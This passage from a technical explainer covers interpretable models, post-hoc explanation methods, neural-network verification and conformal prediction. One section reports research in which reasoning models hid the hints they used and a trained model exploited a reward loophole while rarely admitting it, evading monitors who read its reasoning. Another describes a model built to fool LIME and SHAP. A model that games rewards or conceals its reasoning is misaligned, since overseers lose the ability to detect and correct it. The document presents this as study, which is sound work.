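Rudin answers that a large model can still give short explanations. A lender might refuse a loan if any of several hundred combinations of conditions applies, such as a recent missed payment and a high share of late accounts. An applicant who meets that combination needs to see only that one, because it fully explains the refusal. But she may also meet two others and be refused again after fixing the first. A regulator looking for an unlawful rule would still have to check every combination.

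The accuracy gap is much wider for images, speech and free text, and for machines that steer directly from raw sensor data. Rudin agrees that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech. An additive model for the landing camera would need a curve for the brightness of each pixel, but those curves would be meaningless because the same pixel may show the runway in one photograph and grass in the next. The word "pneumonia" in a doctor's note means something different after "no sign of". For broad tasks of this kind, no readable model comes close to the accuracy of a large neural network. The transformers that researchers rebuilt from 200-word descriptions performed only narrow tasks.

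Engineers can have a neural network measure something meaningful, such as the angle of the runway, and pass it to a readable formula. People can check the formula, but they can't follow how the network measured the angle. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, the formula will give the wrong answer even though its arithmetic is correct.

Prototype networks are designed to make the image processing itself readable. During training, such a network selects parts of the training images as typical examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow or the feathers of a blue jay. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes, scores each match for similarity, and adds up the weighted scores for each species. It can display the matches that led to its answer. This explanation is not post hoc, because the network uses these scores to reach the answer.

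Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from, though harder to train. Her later survey with colleagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), extends the claim to several other designs and to some of the most challenging image benchmarks. These results contradict the idea that an image model must be completely opaque to be accurate. But the similarity scores still come from ordinary neural network layers, so a birdwatcher can see that the network matched two heads but not whether it relied on their colour, their shape or the blurred leaves behind them.

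Rudin's account of prototype networks includes no experiment on whether people understand the matches correctly. Researchers could test this by asking people how similar pairs of image parts look and comparing the answers with the network's scores. If the two often differed, people would misunderstand the explanation even though it displayed the right matches. Benchmarks of readable models for tables have a similar gap. Billa and colleagues judged their models' simplicity by counting terms or tree branches, because they had no objective way to compare how well people understand different kinds of model.

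## Do explanations of an opaque model describe what it did?

When no readable model is accurate enough, developers often keep the opaque one and add a post-hoc explanation. Lenders do this to write refusal notices, and the makers of the FDA's mammogram program might have to do it to name the variables behind a recommendation. The explanation can be wrong about the model, or it can be right and still lead its reader to a false conclusion, which is harder to notice.

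### Four ways to explain one output

LIME explains an output by fitting a simple model around a single case. To explain the six units of insulin, it makes thousands of copies of the patient's record, with small random changes to the numbers in each. It runs the network on every copy and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the real record. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe it, LIME looks for the formula that minimises

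sum over all copies of [closeness × (network's output − formula's output)²] + penalty for complexity

The weights in this formula are the explanation. They might show, for instance, that 10 more grams of carbohydrate would add 0.9 units.

LIME works on any model that people can run, but its answer depends on how widely the copies vary. Suppose the network recommends six units for every meal up to 45 grams, and one more unit for each 5 grams above that. If the copies range from 38 to 42 grams, LIME shows that the meal has no effect. If they range from 20 to 60 grams, it shows a clear effect. Each answer describes the network correctly over its range, but a patient who sees only the weights doesn't know which range they cover.

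SHAP compares an output with a baseline and divides the difference among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. Because the result depends on the order, it averages over all orders:

input's share = average over all orders of (output with the input added − output just before)

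Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP replaces missing inputs with values from a set of background records. The number of input combinations doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so the software usually estimates each input's share from a sample of combinations.

The background matters even for the simple insulin formula, which gives six units for 40 grams of carbohydrate and a blood sugar reading of 10. If the background patients eat 60 grams and have a reading of 8, their dose is seven units. SHAP then assigns −2 units to the meal and +1 to the blood sugar, which correctly explains why this dose is one unit below theirs. But a patient who asks where her six units came from needs to hear "four for the food and two for the blood sugar". SHAP gives that answer only if the background is someone who eats nothing and has a reading of 6.

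For images, developers often use saliency maps, which colour the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other kinds process the gradient to make the map clearer. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with a blood sugar of 8 instead of 10, the network would have recommended five units". The CJEU suggested that this kind of explanation could be enough for CK. Such statements are easy to check, but *TRACE* (2026) notes that they don't reveal the model's logic, which a regulator auditing the whole model may need.

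### A correct attribution that misleads

SHAP can mislead people even when it makes no mistake. Suppose a lender's model predicts these risks of default:

| Applicant has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.10 |
| Low income only | 0.20 |
| Late payments only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

An applicant has both factors, so her risk is 0.80. SHAP compares her with someone who has neither, and there are two orders in which to add the factors:

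| Order | Low income adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Late payments first | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The two shares add up to 0.70, which is exactly the difference between 0.80 and 0.10.

Suppose the lender accepts anyone with a risk below 0.35. The applicant sees that low income contributed 0.30, so she expects her risk to fall to 0.50 if she earns more. By the same reasoning, she expects it to fall to 0.40 if she clears up her late payments. She concludes that neither change would be enough and doesn't apply again. But the first table shows that her risk would fall to 0.30 with a higher income, or to 0.20 without the late payments, so either change would get her the loan.

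She was misled because the factors interact. Low income adds 0.10 on its own and late payments add 0.20, but together they add another 0.40. SHAP assigns half of this extra risk to each factor, whereas removing either factor would eliminate all of it. Without the interaction, the risk with both factors would be only 0.40, SHAP's shares would be 0.10 and 0.20, and the applicant could correctly read them as the effect of removing each factor.

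*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers publish extra information with SHAP values, including whether the values connect to the prediction. It acknowledges that the values can connect to the prediction only if the model has no strong interactions. Developers often choose an opaque model because it can represent interactions that a plain sum can't.

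### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is much more general. The paper studies methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the inputs' shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the background records. It is linear if, whenever a model merely adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect.

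For a model with one input, completeness alone determines the answer:

share = output for this case − average output on the background records

Suppose a network calculates doses from blood sugar alone. It recommends six units for a patient whose reading is 10, and its average recommendation is also six. An explanation that divides the difference between the two among the inputs therefore gives blood sugar a share of zero. This shows only that her dose is average. She might conclude that her reading made no difference, but the dose could be rising steeply, falling or flat at 10.

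Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any number of inputs. If the class of models is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, any behaviour near the case, such as "the dose rises with blood sugar", can occur in a model with any share for that input. The share depends partly on the model's outputs for very different patients, so someone constructing the model can adjust those outputs to produce any chosen share without changing anything near the case.

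Such an attribution alone therefore can't reliably show whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Suppose a reader has a rule for deciding this from the shares. If the rule is guaranteed to be right at least 70% of the time when the output would rise, whatever the model, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 30% of the time when the output would fall. She could match those guarantees by ignoring the explanation and guessing "rising" 70% of the time.

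This theorem covers the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on the networks that developers actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets of tables and images, training ten networks for each. They checked whether each method could be used to predict if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. They found the true answers by changing the input and running the network. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image result is less worrying because the questions concerned single pixels, and few people need to know what one pixel does.

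They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, a lender that wants to tell the applicant how a higher income would change the result can enter a higher income and see that the model returns 0.30.

The copy of the insulin network that adds six units for a new sensor shows that direct questions help only people who know what to ask. SHAP would not distinguish the copy from the original either, because neither the patient nor anyone in the background records has the new sensor, so it gets a share of zero in both networks. The gradient does distinguish them, because the dose rises by six units per unit of v in the copy and does not change with v in the original. Shakhovska and colleagues use a sensitivity measure of this kind to tell such models apart. They suggest auditing closed models at the vendor or in secure facilities.

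### Saliency maps of random networks

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on several networks, including Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs. They replaced Inception v3's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers closest to the output, and drew new maps after each stage.

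Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps for a network with entirely random weights as for the trained network. The maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network. A radiologist could see a sharp outline of the lungs in such a map and be reassured by it, even if the network had never been trained.

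Simple gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed as the weights became random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a bird, people could still make out the bird after several stages of randomization. But the map also shows whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, and this information became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily miss this change.

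Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong labels for more than 95% of the training images and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, almost any method will highlight it, because there is little else to highlight. The researchers therefore put two objects in each picture and trained networks to classify one of them. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. So the method can respond to what a network has learned, but the original test is still a fair warning about photographs with one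 main object. A chest X-ray is closer to that case than to a picture of two separate objects.

### Models built to deceive an explanation

A company that wanted to hide a discriminatory model could take advantage of the way LIME and SHAP work. Both run the model on artificial records, and many of these look unrealistic. One might describe a 19-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish the artificial records from real ones, and built a model of the form

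output = biased model's output, if the record looks real
output = harmless model's output, if it looks artificial

They tried this on the records of 6,172 defendants with COMPAS scores. The biased model classified every African-American defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk, without using any other information. The harmless model used only a meaningless factor that the researchers had added to the data. On defendants whom they had held back for testing, the results were:

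| Explanation method | Race lost its place as the top factor | Combined model agreed with the biased model |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100% | 100% |
| SHAP | 84% | 91% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 in the biased model. The combined model still based its decision on race alone, but LIME gave race a weight of zero and the meaningless factor a weight of 0.42.

An honest lender has no such detector, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary explanations are wrong. But it does mean that a regulator can't rely on LIME or SHAP to clear a model if the company has a reason to hide something. Using both methods may help a little, since models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. A better check would be to change only the race in real records, the same test that could settle the dispute over COMPAS. The detector would probably classify many of these edited records as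 real, so the combined model's bias would show in its decisions. An inspector with access to the code could also find the detector itself.

### Explanations that change with the model

Honest explanations can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses two strongly correlated factors, an applicant's income and their ratio of debt to income. If a lender trains the same type of model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training, SHAP may rank income first in about half the models and the debt ratio first in the others. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings of this kind. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, so other teams should check this figure.

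The main theorem has a short proof. Suppose two equally accurate models use the same two factors, but one relies more on the first and the other relies more on the second. A ranking faithful to each model must then differ between them, so it can't be stable. The only way to keep it stable is to call the factors equal, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

One proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their SHAP values, which reduced the share of rankings that flip to below 1%. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know which factors tend to matter in the data. It is less suitable for an adverse-action notice, because the lender used one particular model to refuse the applicant. If that model relied mostly on income, an average that ranks income and another factor equally is stable but does not describe how that model reached its decision.

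The explanation also depends on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that, on every dataset, SHAP and LIME gave systematically different explanations for tree-based and linear models that made identical predictions. The explanations can both be right, because models can reach the same output in different ways, just as 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both make 4. But a lender choosing between two equally accurate models may not realise that it is also choosing which reasons its applicants will receive.

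Explanation methods can also disagree about the same model. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on tabular data and found that none was best in every setting. It recommends choosing a method by its measured accuracy on similar problems rather than by its reputation.

### What an explanation can be used for

People who dispute a decision need more than a faithful explanation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that counterfactuals give an applicant who believes she was wrongly refused very little she can use to contest the decision.

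An explanation of a decision may not show whether the decision was correct. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned 10 euros more a month. She finds it absurd to treat two almost identical people differently. The model may have been wrong to refuse her, or it may be wrong to approve someone who earns 10 euros more. Any lender with a cut-off also has to refuse some people who only just miss it. LIME has the same limitation. If it shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, something is probably wrong with the model near her case, but its decision about her could still be correct.

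Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a lender's own standards, make it reverse its decision. The applicant's data may be wrong, as Glenn Rodriguez's were. Other equally well-supported models may give a different result for her. She may also have important evidence that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better job. An attribution chart provides none of this evidence, though an explanation that names the data used can help her find a wrong entry.

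Scientists and engineers can test what an explanation suggests, unlike a refused applicant, who can't experiment on the lender's model. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe research that used SHAP to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow. Engineers then rewarded a flow-control system for acting on those structures, and it controlled the flow very effectively. If SHAP had picked out the wrong structures, poor results would probably have revealed the mistake. Vinuesa and colleagues favour explanation methods but warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and they want researchers to check whether each one corresponds to a real causal influence.

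### Explanations with guarantees

A formal explanation comes with a mathematical proof. One kind is a set of inputs that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Such sets are easy to find in Rudin's rule list for predicting rearrest. If a 19-year-old man has four prior offences, his age and sex are enough to guarantee a prediction of arrest. His four prior offences alone are also enough. Both explanations are provably correct, so somebody still has to choose which one to give.

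For an opaque model, the proof has to cover every possible value of the inputs outside the set. If a model has 20 yes-or-no inputs and the explanation names five, the other 15 have 32,768 combinations, which a computer can try one by one. With 100 inputs, the other 95 have about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations. Proof methods for neural networks avoid trying each combination but still require a lot of computing.

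Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, try to spend this effort on the most dangerous mistakes. Their method, ViTaX, can ask how safely a network distinguishes a stop sign from a 60 km/h sign. It works roughly as follows:

1. The user chooses an image of a stop sign, the dangerous alternative and a maximum change in brightness.
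2. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they could push the network towards "60".
3. It takes a group of pixels from the top of the ranking and calculates limits on the network's scores for every permitted change to them.
4. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is still above the highest possible score for "60", the group is safe, and ViTaX tries a larger one. Otherwise it tries a smaller one.

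Each attempt halves the range of possible group sizes, so an image with 1,024 inputs needs about ten proofs instead of 1,024. The search returns the largest group for which the proof succeeds. ViTaX can guarantee that the network will still score "stop" above "60" even if all these pixels change by the permitted amount in any direction.

This guarantee is real, whereas a saliency map only looks precise, but it is narrow. It assumes that all other pixels stay unchanged. It rules out a third answer, such as "no passing", only if the user also checks that alternative. It also shows how stable the answer is, not why the network gave it. If the network recognises stop signs by a pole in the background, ViTaX can prove that the answer is stable without revealing that the network gave it for a bad reason.

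Wang and colleagues report that their explanations were over 30% more faithful than those of existing methods, by their own measure. They tested ViTaX on handwritten digits and letters, traffic signs, and a network that helps aircraft taxi. They say verification takes a lot of computation, and the networks they tested are tiny compared with current language models. Waiting for a proof is feasible for an engineer examining one traffic-sign network, but would be much harder for a bank that sends thousands of notices a day.

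### What language models write about their reasoning

A language model can explain its own answer, and many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more promising than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses that text when it produces the answer. But the model can also use anything else in its input, and nothing forces it to mention what it used.

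To test whether a model's stated reasoning describes what it did, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then ask again with a note in the input that indicates D. If the model switches to D, the note almost certainly caused the change, though in a few cases the model would have switched by chance. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the note. In the worst case, it leaves the note out and gives a long, sensible argument for D.

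Researchers at Anthropic ran this test for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. They also trained a model on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time. In most of these tasks it mentioned the loophole less than 2% of the time, so someone checking its reasoning for cheating would almost always have missed it.

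The test measures only whether a model leaves out one planted cause. A model could mention every hint and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning, and the test can't be used on a model that ignores hints. The hints are also artificial, and the models tested date from early 2025.

Written reasoning is probably a more reliable record of what a model did when the model can't solve the problem without it. If a dose takes six steps to calculate and the model can't do them all without writing, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Researchers can test this by changing one of the written numbers and letting the model continue. If the final dose changes accordingly, the model was using the text; if not, it reached the dose at least partly by other means.

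Newer results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' own explanations helped an observer predict their behaviour. Such explanations are therefore informative on the whole, but a judge or a doctor cannot tell from this result whether a particular one is faithful. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its flagship model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that it is harder to detect problems in the model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. A company that relies on reading a model's reasoning for safety therefore has to check that this still works for each new model.

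An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument. If a model writes "this patient's kidneys are failing, so halve the dose", a doctor can check the kidney results and decide whether halving the dose makes sense, even if the model got the dose from somewhere else. But a good argument doesn't help a loan applicant who suspects sex discrimination. The lender's language model may list her debts accurately and argue convincingly that they justify a refusal, although it would have approved a man with the same debts. Only a faithful explanation, or a direct test with the sex changed, would reveal this.

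### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid these problems by studying the calculations inside a network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

Researchers have found structure in neural networks. In image networks, early layers detect edges and later layers respond to more complex patterns. In language networks, some nodes track quotation marks or brackets. Researchers have also identified circuits, groups of connected parts that perform a recognisable task. One example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and helps predict that the same word will follow it again. If a report mentions "Dr Okafor" and later contains another "Dr", the induction head makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word.

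Most individual nodes are harder to interpret, because a single node can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. Suppose one layer has 1,000 nodes. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of perhaps 50,000 patterns and tries to rebuild the layer's 1,000 numbers by adding up only a few dozen of them. Its training minimises

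error in rebuilding the layer + λ × amount of pattern activity

where λ sets the price of using more patterns. Researchers then look at which inputs activate a pattern and give it a name. By mid-2024 they could do this for models with billions of weights.

For the insulin network, researchers might find a pattern that is active only for patients from clinic 7. They could switch it off, run the network again and see the dose fall by four units. This would be much stronger evidence than a SHAP value, because they would have changed the suspected cause inside the network and observed the effect. This kind of test could also reveal a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

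Such findings can't serve as an account of a decision, for several reasons. The autoencoder never rebuilds the layer perfectly, and the part it misses could contain the reason that matters. Barez and colleagues also discuss patterns that duplicate each other, split one concept into several, or differ when researchers retrain the autoencoder from another random start. Two competent teams could therefore produce different descriptions of the same network. To trace a chain of calculations, researchers often replace parts of the original model with a more readable model, which may behave differently from the original, as with LIME.

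Researchers can also mistake information that is present in the network for information that the network uses. They might be able to read a patient's sex from the network's internal state even though that information has no effect on the dose. Switching off one pattern that carries the information can settle whether that pattern affects the dose, but the network may store the same information in several places.

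A regulator needs a method that gives different examiners the same answer and has a known error rate, which the field doesn't have yet. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about a network's internals, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of using these methods for safety. They are also unsure whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that ordinary tests miss. An examiner would also need access to the model's weights, which companies often keep secret.

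An operator has less time than a developer and needs an answer that has already been checked. A doctor deciding whether to give six units can't wait for a research team, and a list of active patterns would help her only if somebody had already checked what each one means for her patient. Developers can use the same list now, because they can treat each pattern as a hypothesis and test it before they change the network.

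## Can it be proved that a neural network stays within limits?

Nobody has to understand how a network works to prove that it stays within limits. Engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to show that

f(x) is in Y for every x in X

where f is the network. In the insulin example from the first section, X contains the low blood sugar readings with small meals, and Y contains every dose of up to one unit. If the verifier finds an input in X whose output is outside Y, engineers can run the network on this counterexample and see the failure for themselves. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

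### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks use nodes that apply a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Take a tiny network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to work out the smallest and largest values each part can have. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

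The bound is loose because the method ignores that both parts depend on the same x. One part reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the other only when x is 0. In a large network the looseness builds up from layer to layer, and the verifier might prove only that a dose is between −400 and 900 units.

We can get a tighter bound by splitting the range at x = 0.5. Below 0.5, the first ReLU is always 0 and the second is at most 1. Above 0.5, it is the other way round. So y is at most 1 in both halves, and 1 is its true maximum.

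Splitting works because it fixes each ReLU as either on, passing its input along unchanged, or off, giving 0. For each combination of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to calculate. But each extra ReLU can double the number of combinations. Ten ReLUs give up to 1,024, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

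Many cases are impossible. The two ReLUs in our example can't both be on, because x can't be above and below 0.5 at once. In a larger network, a verifier that finds such a conflict can discard every case that contains it.

Verifiers can also avoid some splits by using sloping lines instead of fixed limits. If z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. The first part of our network is therefore at most x, and the second is at most 1 − x. Adding them gives

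y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1

This finds the true maximum without splitting, because each line is a function of x. The lines are rarely this exact in a real network, so a verifier still has to split some ReLUs.

### Forty-five networks that avoid collisions

Katz and colleagues tried their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had replaced a 2-gigabyte table of advice with 45 neural networks, each covering a different combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each one receives the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft, the intruder, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong turn to the left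 or right (3 degrees a second). The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these couldn't cover every distance and angle in between.

Each network has 300 ReLUs, far too many to check every case. Reluplex begins by treating the number that enters a ReLU and the number that leaves it as unrelated, which makes the problem easy to solve. It then repairs the ReLUs whose numbers don't match, and splits one into on and off only after repairing it five times. Often it had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs before it could settle all the others. These are the results for ten properties:

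| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
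| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

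A counterexample can reveal either a fault in the network or a property that is too strict. The 35 networks that failed the second property tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. This later turned out to be acceptable, so the property had been too strict. The "weak left" counterexample was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

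### What verifiers can do now

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the VNN-COMP competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the organisers set 186 problems using the same ACAS Xu networks and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three of the seven verifiers solved them all. A job that took days in 2017 now takes at most a few hours, though this is partly because computers have improved.

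The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping lines with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Its results show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Weights | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 | 0 | 75 |
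| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGG16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | At most 20 minutes on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The verifier settled every VGG16 problem but only five in eight of the transformer problems, although VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger transformer. Transformers use operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to enclose between lines. Also, only one pixel could change in some of the VGG16 problems. The transformer and CIFAR-100 sets leave out problems that were easy to prove, so the numbers of proofs are not typical success rates.

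The transformers in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly. Language models have billions of weights, far more than any network in this table. Even for the sentence classifiers, the verifier doesn't check the language model that turns each sentence into 30 numbers, only the small network that classifies those numbers.

The traffic sign results show that an accurate network isn't necessarily robust. Two of the three networks recognise more than 95% of German signs, but the verifier couldn't prove any of the 45 properties, which required the answer to stay the same when the pixels changed slightly. In 43 cases, it found a slight change that altered the answer.

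Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. One set of 50 problems contained only false properties, with counterexamples that are hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the set, found a counterexample to each one. NeuralSAT, which came second in the competition, reported 12 of the false properties as proved, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. A regulator should therefore not accept a proof just because a leading verifier reports one. Kaulen and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

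The organisers also found that an input can violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the computers round numbers differently. So a proof about the network on a developer's computer may not hold exactly for the copy in an aircraft.

These results may already be out of date. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next competition for July 2026.

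### Which requirements can engineers write in numbers?

A verifier can only prove what engineers can state precisely. "Do not turn towards the intruder" is easy to state for ACAS Xu because engineers can write it using only numbers that the network receives or produces. X contains the distances, angles and speeds that count as near and approaching from the left, and Y contains the outputs in which "strong right" has the lowest score.

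Even this shows only that the advice is right at each moment. It doesn't prove that the aircraft will not collide, because that also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, deals with this wider problem by testing verifiers on networks together with the systems those networks steer, as Sasaki and colleagues explain in its 2026 report. Proofs about the whole system need a mathematical description of how the machine moves, and they apply to the real machine only if that description is accurate. For instance, one VNN-COMP problem concerns the stability of a drone, but it uses a small network to imitate the drone's real motion.

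"Recognise every pedestrian" is much harder to state. X would have to contain every possible image of a pedestrian, including people in costumes, behind parked cars or carrying ladders. Engineers would need a rule that decides, for any grid of pixels, whether it shows a pedestrian. If they had such a rule, they could use it in the car instead of the network.

Researchers usually prove something else instead. They take a photograph that the network classifies correctly and require the answer to stay the same for every image x′ that satisfies

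largest difference between a pixel value in x′ and in the photograph ≤ ε

This property is called robustness to small perturbations. In the transformer problems, ε was 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale. An image in these problems has 3,072 values, and each can stay the same or move one step up or down. That gives about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, so a proof covers far more images than any test could. But all of these images look the same to a person. If the pedestrian turns around or opens an umbrella, many pixels change by much more than one step, and the proof no longer applies.

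Showing that a network is robust on the photographs checked also doesn't show that it is robust on others. Nor does robustness make a network correct, since one that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust. Wang and colleagues used their stop sign example to point out that the usual definition of robustness also treats harmless and deadly mistakes alike.

Several problems in the competition are closer to what engineers want. In one, a simplified object detector passes if at least one of its boxes still marks the same object after small changes to the image. Another set lets the camera move, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

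A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate pictures of the road from the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. Verifiers can then try to prove that the network being tested estimates the distance correctly in every picture the generator can produce for a certain range of those five numbers. Three verifiers solved all 21 problems of this kind. This is much closer to "always see the car ahead", but the proof covers only what the generator can draw, so it excludes snow if the generator never learned to draw it.

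### Conformal prediction

When engineers can't prove that a model is never wrong, they may still be able to limit how often it is wrong. Conformal prediction does this for almost any model, without access to its weights, by attaching a margin of error to its outputs.

Suppose the developers of the insulin network set aside 999 patients whose records they didn't use in training. For each one, they calculate a score, the difference between the network's dose and the specialist's. They want the margin to be too small for at most 1% of new patients, so they sort the scores and pick the one with the rank

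(999 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 990

If the 990th smallest score is 2.4 units, the system adds a margin of 2.4 units above and below every recommendation. A patient whose recommended dose is 6 units would see a range from 3.6 to 8.4.

If a new patient comes from the same population as the 999, her score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It is above the threshold only if it is one of the ten largest, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000. So at least 99% of the time, the range contains the dose the specialist would have chosen. This is true even if the network is very inaccurate, but the range would then be too wide to be useful.

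The 99% is an average over all patients. Suppose 2% of them have failing kidneys. If all the errors occur in this group, the range is wrong for half of its members, even though the overall error rate is still 1%. The developers could calculate a separate threshold for the group, but they would need at least 99 of these patients to guarantee a 1% error rate. A typical sample of 999 contains only about 20.

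It is also an average over all the samples the developers might have drawn. With any one sample of 999, the true error rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

Like other statistical limits, this one fails under distribution shift. If the hospital starts treating a different population, the new patients' scores are no longer equally likely to take each rank, but the system will still display a margin of 2.4 units.

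In the competition, a statistical guarantee may have been mistaken for a proof. The verifier NNV, which can use a method based on conformal prediction for large networks, reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties held, far more than α,β-CROWN could prove. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences, 19 of the 190 turned out to be false. If NNV used its statistical method here, these errors aren't surprising, because a property can hold for almost every image in a set and still have a counterexample.

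### Certifying a model from outside

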